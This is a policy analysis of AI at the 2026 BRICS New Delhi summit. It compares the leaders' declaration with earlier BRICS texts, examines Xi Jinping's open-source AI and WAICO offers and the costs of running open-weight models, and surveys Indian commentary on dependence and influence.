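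The placement of the passage shows that the leaders in New Delhi treated AI mainly as a source of growth, whereas in Rio they had treated it as a problem of global governance that needed its own statement. In the full Chinese text, 新京报网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（全文）* (2026), the governance chapter covers the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization but has no paragraph on AI.

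The economic chapter also contains some more practical items. According to 人民网, the leaders welcomed the start of work at the BRICS Centre for Industrial Competences. The centre, which the group set up with the UN's industrial development agency, organises exchanges on using AI in manufacturing. The leaders also recognised a working group on smart manufacturing and robotics for its work on automated factories, shared solutions, standards and training. They encouraged every member to nominate a national branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, and took note of a Chinese proposal for a BRICS network for cooperation on digital ecosystems, with its own information portal. These arrangements for exchanging experience are modest, but they give specific bodies work to do.

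| | Rio statement, July 2025 | Foreign ministers' text, May 2026 | BRICS Declaration, September 2026, as summarised by 人民网 and webindia123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is recognised | AI can advance development but brings many risks | AI is an "immense opportunity"; it creates jobs and displaces workers | AI offers huge opportunities for growth and sustainable development |
| What is called for | Access to technology, fair competition, data governance, bias audits and human oversight | Cooperation on access, safety, energy efficiency, science and risk | Cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable |
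| What is promised | To seek a common position and coordinate in international forums | To implement the Rio statement | No specific promise reported |
| Who is to act | Governments in the lead, with companies, researchers and civil society | The members, with no body or deadline named | No body reported for AI governance; an industrial centre for exchanges on manufacturing |
| Role of the UN | The centre of global AI governance | None in the AI paragraphs, except through the Rio statement | None reported in AI governance; a UN agency is partner in the industrial centre |
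| Open source | Encouraged, in line with national policies | Not mentioned | No mention reported |

India kept its main addition from May, an emphasis on AI for growth and social good with the Global South as the chief beneficiary. BRICS had already dropped the Rio guidelines on competition, copyright, audits and AGI from its wording by May, and none of them appears in the summaries of the September text.

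It is harder to say whether India kept the congratulations on its own summit. 人民网 mentions Shanghai and not New Delhi, but Xinhua selected the passages for Chinese readers and clearly favoured Chinese initiatives, so the omission is weak evidence that the leaders left the congratulations out.

The Chinese versions are also an uncertain guide to the declaration's wording. The English text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) has "a brighter shared future for the international community". At the same point, 新京报网 has the Chinese phrase for a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's best-known slogans. In the passage on science and technology, the Chinese summary commits the leaders to developing "new quality productive forces", another of Xi's terms. China may have won that term in the negotiations, or its translators may have added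 it.

### What Modi said about technology

Modi announced the declaration's adoption in his closing remarks to the session on global governance. According to IANS's *New Delhi Declaration gives clear direction to shared resolve* (2026), he told the other leaders that they now had to "convert these resolutions into concrete results". The declaration contained few resolutions on AI that could be turned into concrete results.

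His sharper remark on technology was a warning against the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals". A country weaponises a supply when it uses others' dependence on that supply to put pressure on them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. India buys from both. The warning therefore suited a government that wants to avoid depending on either power, and Modi could give it in front of Xi without appearing to speak for Washington.

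The declaration comes closest to this idea in its passage on sanctions. In the text published by 新京报网, the leaders condemn unilateral measures that break international law, especially economic sanctions, and say these deepen the digital divide. The foreign ministers had used nearly the same words in May. This complaint is narrower than Modi's. Russia and Iran, both under heavy Western sanctions, have an obvious interest in it, and China has no reason to read it as a criticism of its own mineral exports. The leaders also reaffirmed their cooperation on resilient, secure and stable value chains, according to 人民网. That covers Modi's concern in general terms, without suggesting that any BRICS member might be contributing to the problem.

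### No endorsement for Xi's proposals

The BRICS Declaration endorses neither the open-source AI community that Xi proposed at the summit nor WAICO, the organisation that China had founded two months earlier. Xinhua's Chinese summary mentions neither, though it includes China's removal of tariffs for 53 African countries, its biodiversity fund in Kunming, a trade forum that it is hosting and its proposal for a digital network. Because Xinhua favours Chinese initiatives, it is unlikely to have left out the leaders' support for Xi's main offers on AI.

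The omission shows that Xi's proposals did not become BRICS policy. Members can join WAICO or the open-source community individually, but China cannot say that the eleven-member group has asked them to. The leaders were also more cautious about WAICO than about the digital network, which they "noted". They acknowledged the Shanghai conference, repeating a phrase that the ministers had used before WAICO existed, but did not extend the acknowledgement to WAICO.

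India may have blocked the endorsement. It had a motive, since it was promoting its own approach, and as chair it had unusual influence over the draft. But the omission has other possible explanations. Xi presented the open-source community only at the summit, by which time negotiators had probably settled most of the text. Timing cannot explain the absence of WAICO, which had existed since July. China may not have asked for an endorsement, perhaps because it preferred to sign up members one at a time, or because it expected a refusal and wanted to avoid a public one. A member other than India may have objected, and consensus texts do not record who opposed what.

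The Rio statement gave any reluctant member a good argument against creating another organisation in Shanghai, because the leaders had agreed to avoid duplication "at all costs" and to strengthen AI governance through the UN. China could reply that the same guideline allows for complementary frameworks. The statement doesn't settle the matter, and China can raise it again when it takes over the chair in 2027.

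### Results from other meetings

Few of the year's several hundred BRICS meetings produced anything specific on AI. In May the foreign ministers reported two developments in related infrastructure: a task force on submarine cables between BRICS countries and a "Startup Knowledge Hub". Better cables would help countries access AI services hosted abroad, but the ministers' *Chair’s Statement and Outcome Document* describes only a feasibility study and discussions.

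The national science academies devoted their own forum to AI. In a joint statement on using AI for sustainable development, the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) argued that AI capability remains concentrated in a few countries and firms and that this deepens the digital divide. The academies described the problem more directly than the ministers, who spoke only of improving access. They could be more direct because academies advise governments and do not negotiate on their behalf.

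### The parliamentary meeting of October 2026

Presiding officers and other representatives of the BRICS parliaments met in New Delhi on 27 October and issued a joint statement. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) lists ten participating countries, and Saudi Arabia is not among them. On AI, the statement used what was by then standard BRICS wording. It repeated much of the AI paragraph from May, including the phrase "immense opportunity" and the call for energy efficiency, science and social good.

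The parliamentarians changed the foreign ministers' call for better "accessibility" to a call for "equitable access", and applied it to knowledge and opportunities as well as AI resources. They added that cooperation should follow each country's priorities and laws. They dropped the phrase about developing trustworthy AI technologies from the list, but still wanted people to develop and use AI safely and reliably.

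The parliamentarians' biggest addition was a call for stronger "digital sovereignty", through the protection of personal data and "resilient national technological ecosystems". The idea had been prominent in the Rio statement but was absent from the ministers' AI paragraphs in May. National parliaments have some power to act on it, because they pass data-protection laws and approve budgets, but their joint statement does not oblige them to.

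The parliamentarians also gave digital public infrastructure more support than the foreign ministers had. According to IANS, they encouraged members to work together on it to improve public services and include more people in the economy, and noted a proposal to launch a repository of such infrastructure. This is much closer to India's own programme than anything in the AI paragraphs of May.

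## What did Xi Jinping offer BRICS on AI?

Xi Jinping made two main offers on AI at the New Delhi summit. On 12 September he invited BRICS countries to take part in WAICO, the organisation China founded in Shanghai in July. The next day he said that China would lead the creation of an open-source AI community for BRICS, support cooperation on large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. The BRICS Declaration endorsed neither offer, but China can go ahead with both without the group's approval.

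### The two speeches

Xi's first speech was mostly about the state of the world and the twentieth anniversary of BRICS. Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026) devotes one sentence to the invitation to WAICO. Xi also urged members to encourage open-source development and proposed that they use AI to promote "new industrialization", with more cooperation on research and supply chains.

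He was more specific on 13 September. In a speech that China's state news agency published as *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (Xi, 2026), he set out five initiatives and put AI first. Three of the others would also help spread Chinese technology. China would push for a BRICS cloud platform for digital industries, help members build smart factories and write standards for them, and set up an alliance to train engineers under standards that all members recognise. The remaining initiative covered trade and investment.

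Xi "proposed" the engineers' alliance and a partnership between special economic zones, both of which need other governments to take part. But he said China "will be a pioneer" in establishing the AI community, so China can open it on its own and let other members join when they like.

It is unclear what kind of community Xi had in mind. The Chinese version of the speech, as reported by the business news outlet Caixin, uses *zhuanqu*, which usually means a special zone or a dedicated section, for instance of a website. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) translates it as "zone". In an open-source community, developers in different countries normally write, test and correct software together. A "zone" might only be a place where Chinese companies post models for BRICS users to download. The official English translation uses "community", so China presumably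 wants foreign readers to expect the more ambitious version.

Xi gave no budget or starting date for the community. He did not name any models, say on what terms members could use them, or offer chips or data centres. The training is the clearest part of the offer, because China had already announced some. According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), China plans about 5,000 training places through cooperation centres in several groupings, including BRICS, the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. That is a modest number for so many countries, but China has experience with such training. Xi told the summit that China's Global Development Initiative had trained more than 200,000 people in five years.

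### What WAICO is

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Xi announced WAICO's creation the next day in his first in-person speech at the annual conference. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the United Nations, though the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

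*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists three priorities for the organisation. The first is to build up members' AI skills through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage them to develop open-source technology together. The third is to support the UN's work on AI, which may help China answer the complaint that it is duplicating that work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's objectives.

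None of these priorities requires a member to use Chinese models or pass particular laws. A Council makes the organisation's decisions and can set up working groups, and a Secretariat carries the decisions out. Any state may join. The Council can also grant observer status to non-members, so a cautious government could follow the work without joining.

To join, a government must sign the agreement and then ratify it under its own procedures. China was the first country to ratify, when its legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily. So when Xi invited BRICS countries in September to help set up the organisation, no member had ratified the agreement and the organisation could not yet do much for them. Three days after the Chinese vote, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that China would keep working to get the organisation running, Xinhua's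 Chinese service reported.

### Which BRICS members have signed

Most BRICS members had signed before Xi invited them. China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia were among the original 29 signatories. Iran signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). India, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were not among the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July, so in practice Xi's invitation was for those four.

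Six of the ten BRICS partner countries had also signed: Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. The list did not include the United States, Japan or any European Union member.

The invitation seems to have had little immediate effect. Eight countries signed in the two weeks after the ceremony, but in November Guo put the total at 38, only one more than at the end of July. He did not name the additional country, but at least three of the four BRICS members had still not signed two months after the summit.

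WAICO has far fewer members than the 90 countries that endorsed India's AI Impact Declaration, but its members join a permanent organisation with its own decision-making body, while the declaration's endorsers accepted only a page or two of voluntary aims. South Africa, the only BRICS member not to endorse India's declaration, was a founding signatory of China's organisation.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that China's earlier attempts to create organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. She thinks this one is more attractive than most, because many developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules written by institutions they did not help build. But she wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she was convinced, and the one new signatory since July would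 probably not change her mind.

### China's argument for open models

China's main argument is that poorer countries need access to AI and that American policy makes access harder. In his July speech, reported in Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), Xi called for help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI". He presumably meant that poor countries benefited late or little from earlier technologies and should not have to wait again. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint Beijing often makes about American restrictions on chips.

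The argument is also political. Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, argued in November that developing countries are badly under-represented in decisions about AI and that governance is fragmented. WAICO is China's answer to the under-representation, although a new organisation may well make governance more fragmented.

At the summit, China presented open-source AI as the alternative to closed American models. It also criticised countries that disrupt supply chains with blacklists, closed systems and technology curbs, according to *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's digest of a Japan Times article.

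Recent events have given this argument some force. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, cites a Politico report about an American order that made the AI company Anthropic cut off foreign access to its latest models. The government later reversed the order, but executives told Politico that it had unnerved them and might undermine the American campaign to sell AI abroad. If a hospital in Addis Ababa had relied on one of those models over the internet, the order could have ended its service overnight, but neither Washington nor Beijing could have deleted a model that the hospital had downloaded to its own computers.

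Chinese models are also good enough to be an alternative. The start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, just before the Shanghai conference. In mid-August it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models. Chatham House says Kimi K3 is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion. That shows strong interest, though one developer may download the same model many times.

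The contrast with the United States is weaker than China suggests, because some American companies also publish open-weight models, such as the chipmaker Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. In New Delhi in February, Michael Kratsios recommended American open models to other governments. A country that wants a model it can keep does not have to choose a Chinese one, although the strongest open-weight models in the summer of 2026 were Chinese.

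### Does a downloaded model make a country independent?

Kimi K3 shows what a country gains from open weights and what it still lacks. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time of its release. A government that stores each parameter in 4 bits (half a byte), a common way of compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, needs 1.4 terabytes of memory for the weights.

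A widely used type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the government needs at least 18 chips just to hold the 1,400-gigabyte model. With 8 bits per parameter it would need 35, and with 16 bits it would need 70.

These chips could not yet serve anyone properly, because the model also needs memory to keep track of the text in each conversation. AI chips often come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum would be three servers, or 24 chips, which would leave about 520 gigabytes for users' conversations. A popular national service would need many such sets of servers.

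Most governments could afford to run a single copy. At 100 rupees per chip per hour, roughly the subsidised price on India's government portal, running 18 chips all year would cost a little less than 16 million rupees, or under $200,000. Few countries have a similar scheme, though, and the bill would grow quickly with the number of users. Retraining the model to work better in Amharic, for example, would take considerably more computing power than running it.

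A country that downloads Kimi K3 therefore does not need Moonshot's permission to keep using it, even after a political quarrel with China. It can also change how the model behaves and run it without sending its citizens' data abroad. But it still depends on chip suppliers, and as far as Xi's speeches show, his offer does little about the supply of chips.

Countries can avoid much of the cost by using smaller models for public services that do not need a frontier one. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored the same way, takes up only 15 gigabytes and fits easily on a single chip. For these services, an open-source community that offered good small models in local languages would probably be more useful than one built around China's largest model.

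### Political limits in Chinese models

Enrique Dans argues in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Chinese models have to respect political restrictions on subjects such as Taiwan, Xinjiang, the Tiananmen protests and the leadership of the Communist Party. He gives no test results for particular models. How much these restrictions matter depends on the use. A model that helps a farmer fill in a loan application may never need to mention Taiwan, but one that teaches history or summarises foreign news for a ministry could mislead people without their noticing.

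Open weights are a partial remedy. Users can retrain a downloaded model to answer questions its developer made it avoid, which they cannot do with a closed model, Chinese or American. But they first have to find the problem, and Dans points out that a model may keep the biases of the place where it was developed even when others are free to modify it. Zweifel-Keegan notes that developers of open models generally do not disclose their training data or methods, so outsiders can test how a model behaves but cannot easily trace why.

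Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, is sceptical for a related reason. Xi said in July that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is developing its own language model, using local government data, minority languages and traditional Chinese characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Taiwan is an extreme case because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, and China would have no similar reason to oppose an Ethiopian or Brazilian model. Still, the example suggests that China does not support cultural diversity in AI when it conflicts with its own political interests.

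### Dependence on Chinese updates and standards

A second worry is that a free model will lead to other kinds of dependence. Dans argues that a country that downloads one may later find that it relies on Chinese chips, cloud services, software tools and updates. China does not have to force anyone if its products are the cheapest and most convenient. Schaefer also sees the popularity of Chinese open-source tools as a rare opportunity for Beijing to make other countries dependent on its technology.

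Xi's other initiatives make this worry more plausible. A ministry might start with a free Chinese model, run it on the proposed BRICS cloud platform, and hire engineers trained to standards that China helped write. It could still switch to another system, but it would have to move its data, change its software and retrain its staff. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards.

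China would also gain free research, Zweifel-Keegan argues, because people abroad who adapt Kimi K3, test it and build tools for it do work that can benefit Chinese developers. This isn't necessarily bad for the other countries, since open-source software has always relied partly on such exchanges. But it makes the offer look more like a commercial strategy than foreign aid.

A defender of the offer could reply that American technology also creates dependence, and often more of it. Customers of a closed model rely on the company for every answer, not only for updates. Dans himself accepts much of this. He thinks countries would do best if Chinese competition broke up the existing oligopolies and lowered prices, provided they did not exchange one form of dependence for another. A downloaded model also makes bargaining easier. A ministry that builds its service so that it can replace Kimi K3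 with another open-weight model can threaten to switch suppliers, but the threat is credible only if the ministry avoids tying its data and software to one country's cloud.

### Who pays for the computing power

Zweifel-Keegan also argues, less generously, that China is open because Beijing cannot afford enough computing power to run AI services for the whole world from its own data centres. When Chinese companies publish their models' weights, other countries have to supply the chips and electricity.

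Running an open-weight model costs money, as the arithmetic for Kimi K3 shows, but users of closed models also pay for computing power, because the company includes it in the price. With an open-weight model, a country can at least choose who runs it, and competition between data centres may push the price down. Small users do not each need 18 chips, because a hosting company can serve many customers from one copy of the model. Cost is a much stronger objection to the claim that open models give poor countries equal access. Brazil can pay for more chips than Ethiopia, so the same free download will be worth more to Brazil.

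### Beijing's own limits on openness

China may not keep publishing its best models. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) was published on the day of Xi's second speech. The BRICS digest also mentions official Chinese commentary suggesting that China should restrict access to its models' most powerful features.

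Restrictions could have several motives. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it is unclear whether officials are worried about AI systems behaving dangerously or about foreigners acquiring valuable Chinese technology. Schaefer says the companies also have a commercial motive. Training the largest models is expensive, and a company can earn more by selling access to a model than by giving it away. She adds that more powerful open models are riskier to release because no one can recall them once people have downloaded them.

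Schaefer read Xi's July speech as a sign that China was not ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. The government took a step in that direction on 16 October, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology freely and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

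Under the draft, companies would not need a licence to export technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and they could use a simplified procedure for other open-source exports. Kimi K3 should therefore remain available, because Moonshot published its weights in July. But if a new model contained a listed technology, its developer would apparently need government approval before publishing the weights, even under the simplified procedure. Xi's promise of an open ecosystem would then depend on Chinese officials approving each such model.

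The draft would also require companies to get permission before deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or an API. If Beijing kept its most capable models in this category, BRICS countries could use them only for as long as the Chinese supplier and its government allowed it. Xi's officials criticise the same kind of dependence on American companies.

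This is still a draft, and the simplified procedure suggests that the government wants to keep exporting open models. Chatham House argues that restrictions would make Chinese models less appealing and could reduce their popularity around the world, so China has a good reason to be careful. Xi did not promise in New Delhi that models in the open-source community and their later versions would stay available, but BRICS members considering the offer could ask China for that commitment.

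### China's turn as chair in 2027

China takes over the BRICS chairship in 2027 and will host the next leaders' summit. Chinese state media have suggested that AI, the digital economy and green development will be among the main subjects. As chair, China will write the first draft of the declaration, so it can propose the endorsement it did not get in New Delhi.

The need for consensus will still limit what China can achieve. Seven members have signed the WAICO agreement and have little reason to object to a sentence welcoming the organisation. Any of the other four could ask for weaker wording, and "takes note of" would be an easy compromise. Members may agree more easily to mention the open-source community, because the Rio statement already encourages open-source development and they would not have to join an organisation to use it. China also has a year to set up the community. If developers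 in India or the Emirates are downloading models from it by the summit, their governments will find it harder to object.

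## How did Indian commentators compare India's approach with Xi's offer?

Indian commentators generally viewed China's open models more favourably than its new organisation, WAICO. Several wanted India to use the models, but even the writer most worried about India's absence from WAICO did not call for it to join. The commentators disagreed about whether a Chinese model that anyone can download makes a country more independent, whether India can influence AI rules from outside WAICO, and what India could offer other developing countries as an alternative to China's offer.

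### Hindustan Times on a "third way"

The most direct comparison appeared on 14 September, the day after Xi proposed the open-source community. *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), a Hindustan Times explainer, called his offer "a reminder of why Delhi endorses a third way forward" in its headline. It compared the offer with India's February summit, which it described as a proposal for an AI path between Washington and Beijing.

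"Third way" is again a journalist's label for a policy that officials mostly described in other terms. The idea that India stands "between" the United States and China also only loosely describes the AI Impact Declaration, which criticises neither country and which both endorsed. The idea fits Modi's speeches better. In February he criticised countries and companies that develop AI in secret, and in September he warned against the weaponisation of technology.

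A government can accept both offers. India's initiatives mostly help governments learn from each other, whereas Xi offered cooperation on models, training and a Chinese-led community of developers. A court in Kenya could copy the courtroom tool in India's Global AI Impact Commons and run it on a Chinese model. Xi's offer may well remind Indians why they don't want to depend on one supplier, but it doesn't give them another supplier.

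That evening the paper published an editorial, *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* (2026). It argued that open-weight models matter most to the Global South, whose languages, public services and research are not commercial priorities for a few Californian companies. But it warned that systems that will decide loans, diagnoses and welfare depend as much on the principles built into them as on compute.

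Chinese companies have no obvious commercial reason to prioritize Marathi or Amharic either, but a university or ministry can adapt an open model to those languages without waiting for the developer.

The warning about principles is harder to answer. If an Indian bank sorts loan applications with a downloaded model that treats irregular income as a sign of risk, it will turn down many farmers, even if it runs the model on its own computers in Mumbai. The bank can retrain the model, but only after someone notices the pattern. American models can have the same fault, so this is a reason to test every model before using it for such decisions, not to refuse Chinese ones in particular.

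### The Hindu on open source as a hedge

The Hindu was warmer about joint work in its editorial of 15 September. According to *AI Cooperation*, a digest of the editorial by the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform, the newspaper saw India on a "middle path", not joining protests against American-led models but still arguing for keeping AI development out of national rivalries. The Hindu thought joint BRICS projects could give middle powers and the Global South new ways to cooperate, and that open-source work could make them less dependent on unpredictable American policy. It also wanted broad, cheap international cooperation to spread defensive AI, which presumably includes tools that find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them.

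The order that briefly cut off Anthropic's foreign users had shown that American policy was unpredictable. But China's proposed export controls might also keep later models from Indian users, which would make Chinese models less useful as a hedge. India would be best protected if it could maintain and improve a model without the original developer. The kind of joint work The Hindu recommended could build that ability if Indian engineers had a real part in it. Xi offered a community led by China but did not say how much of the development other members would do.

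Jaiprakash Ranjan, writing in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, was less sure that India would accept. His article *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) presented the offer as Xi's answer to American restrictions and as diplomacy meant to raise China's standing in technology. He noted that many developing countries already build local-language systems on open Chinese models, and that Xi was trying to give this practice an institutional form within BRICS. But he wrote that India shows little enthusiasm for Chinese technology companies for diplomatic reasons. Chinese analysts quoted in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also saw politics as the obstacle. They thought the two countries had shared interests in AI but needed more political trust to act on them.

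### Gurjit Singh on what China did not get

Gurjit Singh (2026), a former Indian ambassador, focuses more on the BRICS Declaration than on the technology in *Beyond China vs West at BRICS*, a column for The New Indian Express. He accepts that the declaration includes much of Xi's language on subjects such as AI and supply chains. But he argues that it changes the meaning of that language by placing Chinese ideas within a broad agenda for developing countries, rather than turning them into a plan for an alternative order led by China.

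Singh's clearest example is finance, where he says most members want "Chinese finance without Chinese financial dependence". China and Russia want to reduce dependence on Western financial systems and develop alternatives to the dollar. The declaration supports wider use of local currencies but does not propose a common BRICS currency or a formal programme to abandon the dollar. India steered the discussion towards practical measures, such as making national payment systems work together and setting up a BRICS Risk Lab in Gujarat.

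The same distinction applies to AI, where a country may want Chinese models without depending on China for updates, cloud services and standards. Singh's broader claim fits the AI passages fairly well. The leaders acknowledged China's conference in Shanghai and took note of its proposal for a digital network, but they did not endorse WAICO or the open-source community.

"Absorbed" overstates what happened to those two offers, though, because the leaders left them out. Every member remained free to choose, including to sign up with China, as seven already had. India kept its own freedom to stay out but did not persuade the others that staying out was wise.

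Sam (2026) reached a similar view of the summit in *India's Challenge Is To Work With Rival Power Centres*, published in the Free Press Journal. Sam credits India with stopping BRICS from becoming openly anti-Western and says India does not want to replace one dependency with another. None of the three gains Sam lists for India concerns AI, which fairly reflects how little of the declaration dealt with it.

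### Do open Chinese models reduce dependence?

In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, Pranay Kotasthane (2026) of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, separates AI into layers. He places India firmly on the Western side in chips and critical minerals. India belongs to Pax Silica, and the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them all have design centres there. He thinks India is right to work with everyone on models, because anyone with enough compute can download a Chinese model and run it locally without dealing with a Chinese company. He advises India to avoid depending on Chinese AI chips but to remain open to any open-weight model.

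Kotasthane doubts that China will stay open. In July he predicted that it would put export controls, such as licensing requirements or delayed releases, on its most capable open-weight models before 1 January 2028. The October draft rules suggest that China is moving in that direction. If the final rules require a licence to publish a frontier model's weights, his prediction will come true, although the simplified procedure for open-source exports could make the control fairly mild.

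One of his reasons is censorship. He says a Chinese model running outside China will answer questions about Tiananmen Square that the version inside China blocks, which makes open weights a political threat to the Communist Party. This is more optimistic than Enrique Dans's warning that Chinese models carry political restrictions abroad. Both views can be partly right. If a company filters answers only on its own website, downloaded copies of the model are not filtered. But a company can also train the model itself to avoid a subject, and downloaded copies will then avoid it too.

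Amit Kapoor and Mohamed Saad of India's Institute for Competitiveness made the economic case in the Economic Times on 21 July. They compared the prices companies charge per million tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output, against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A public service that sends a model a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back would pay $609 a month with DeepSeek and $11,000 with OpenAI, about 18 times as much.

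They attribute the difference partly to model designs that use only some of their parameters for each query, and partly to fierce competition, cheap electricity and state support. They want India to use both American and Chinese technology in the short term and to invest in its own in the long term. They also consider American models an insecure choice because Washington had restricted foreigners' access to one of them, but they don't mention that the restriction was brief.

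Some Indian start-ups already develop a product on a leading American model and then switch to a Chinese one to save money, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, an explainer that staff at the magazine *India's World* prepared with AI assistance. Worldwide, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, used 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the last week of June, 78 per cent more than from American ones. These figures leave out access that AI companies sell directly, so they probably understate American use.

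Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, is much more worried. India's World quotes him as arguing that deeper dependence on foreign technology, American or Chinese, is a concern because a supplier can shut down access overnight. A supplier can do this to a company that rents a model over the internet, but not to one that runs a downloaded copy.

The low prices Kapoor and Saad cite are also for renting access to a model. A start-up that pays DeepSeek by the token gets the savings but remains exposed in the way Patil describes. If it buys or hires chips to run the model itself, it is much safer but loses some of the savings, and Kapoor and Saad concede that local hosting is still expensive. Indian hosting companies could offer much of the savings and much of the safety, so how strong the case for Chinese models is depends a good deal on whether India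 has enough such companies.

R. P. S. Bhadauria, a retired major general at CLAWS, a New Delhi think tank on land warfare, shares Dans's worry that free models will lead to other kinds of dependence. He expects the training of engineers to be the main cause. Basu Chandola, also of ORF, describes China's openness as a willingness to spread its own technology, which is different from opening its market or letting information flow freely.

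The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) begins with the less strategic explanation that Chinese models cost far less to train than American ones, so giving them away is less generous than it looks. If so, users are exposed to changes in training costs as well as in Beijing's foreign policy, because Chinese companies might stop publishing their weights if training became much more expensive.

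The commentators therefore disagree less about downloaded weights than they first appear to. An Indian institution depends less on foreign companies when it runs a model itself and can modify it. Renting a model only adds another foreign supplier, which is useful for bargaining but gives little protection if both governments restrict access.

### Does staying out of WAICO cost India influence?

Manoj P V, a senior fellow at CPPR, a think tank in Kochi, warned in The Week on 24 July that India's "self-isolation" could work against its interests while other countries built alliances and wrote the rules. Since every other founding member of BRICS had signed the WAICO agreement, he asked whether India's views on AI would carry enough weight at its own summit in September.

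He recognised that India had reasons to stay out. It probably had security concerns, and joining an organisation that presented itself as an alternative to Western frameworks could complicate its other relationships. But he doubted how far India could rely on Western partners when US policy changed so often.

His immediate worry did not come true at the September summit. The BRICS Declaration kept India's emphasis on AI for growth and social good and did not endorse WAICO. But India had the advantage of being chair, so China's turn as chair in 2027 will be a better test of his argument.

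The term "self-isolation" also exaggerates India's distance from the Chinese project. In 2025, before Modi went to China for a Shanghai Cooperation Organisation summit, Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* cited an Economic Times report that India would give the proposed body tentative support without joining. India then sent a delegation led by a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, to the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Manoj does not consider whether India could be an observer.

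It is also unclear how much influence membership would give India. Sytnik (2026), in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, explains that each member has one vote in WAICO's Council, which is supposed to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. Suppose all 38 signatories ratified the agreement and India became the 39th member. If every member voted, 26 votes would pass a decision, and India would need 13 allies to block one. In BRICS, India can keep a sentence out of a declaration on its own if it can withstand pressure from other members.

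Even with equal votes, the members would be unequal, since few have advanced models or much compute. Sytnik, who sits on Russia's BRICS expert council, asks whether WAICO will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or simply extend China's influence.

India's absence would probably matter most for technical standards. Chandola says China is concentrating on areas where it has an advantage, including standards, training and building coalitions of developing countries. At the Shanghai conference, China published an initiative on how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, should connect to and trust one another. If WAICO members adopted a common standard for this, an Indian company selling agents in Indonesia or Brazil might have to follow it, even though India had no vote on it.

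WAICO has shown little sign of gaining that kind of power so far. Bhadauria calls its immediate powers modest and notes that it contains few large economies apart from Brazil and Indonesia. He expects it to gain influence over standards only if it gives members real computing power, models and training. No new country seems to have signed in the two months after Xi's invitation in New Delhi. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, put the membership at 38 in mid-August, and the Chinese foreign ministry gave the same number in November.

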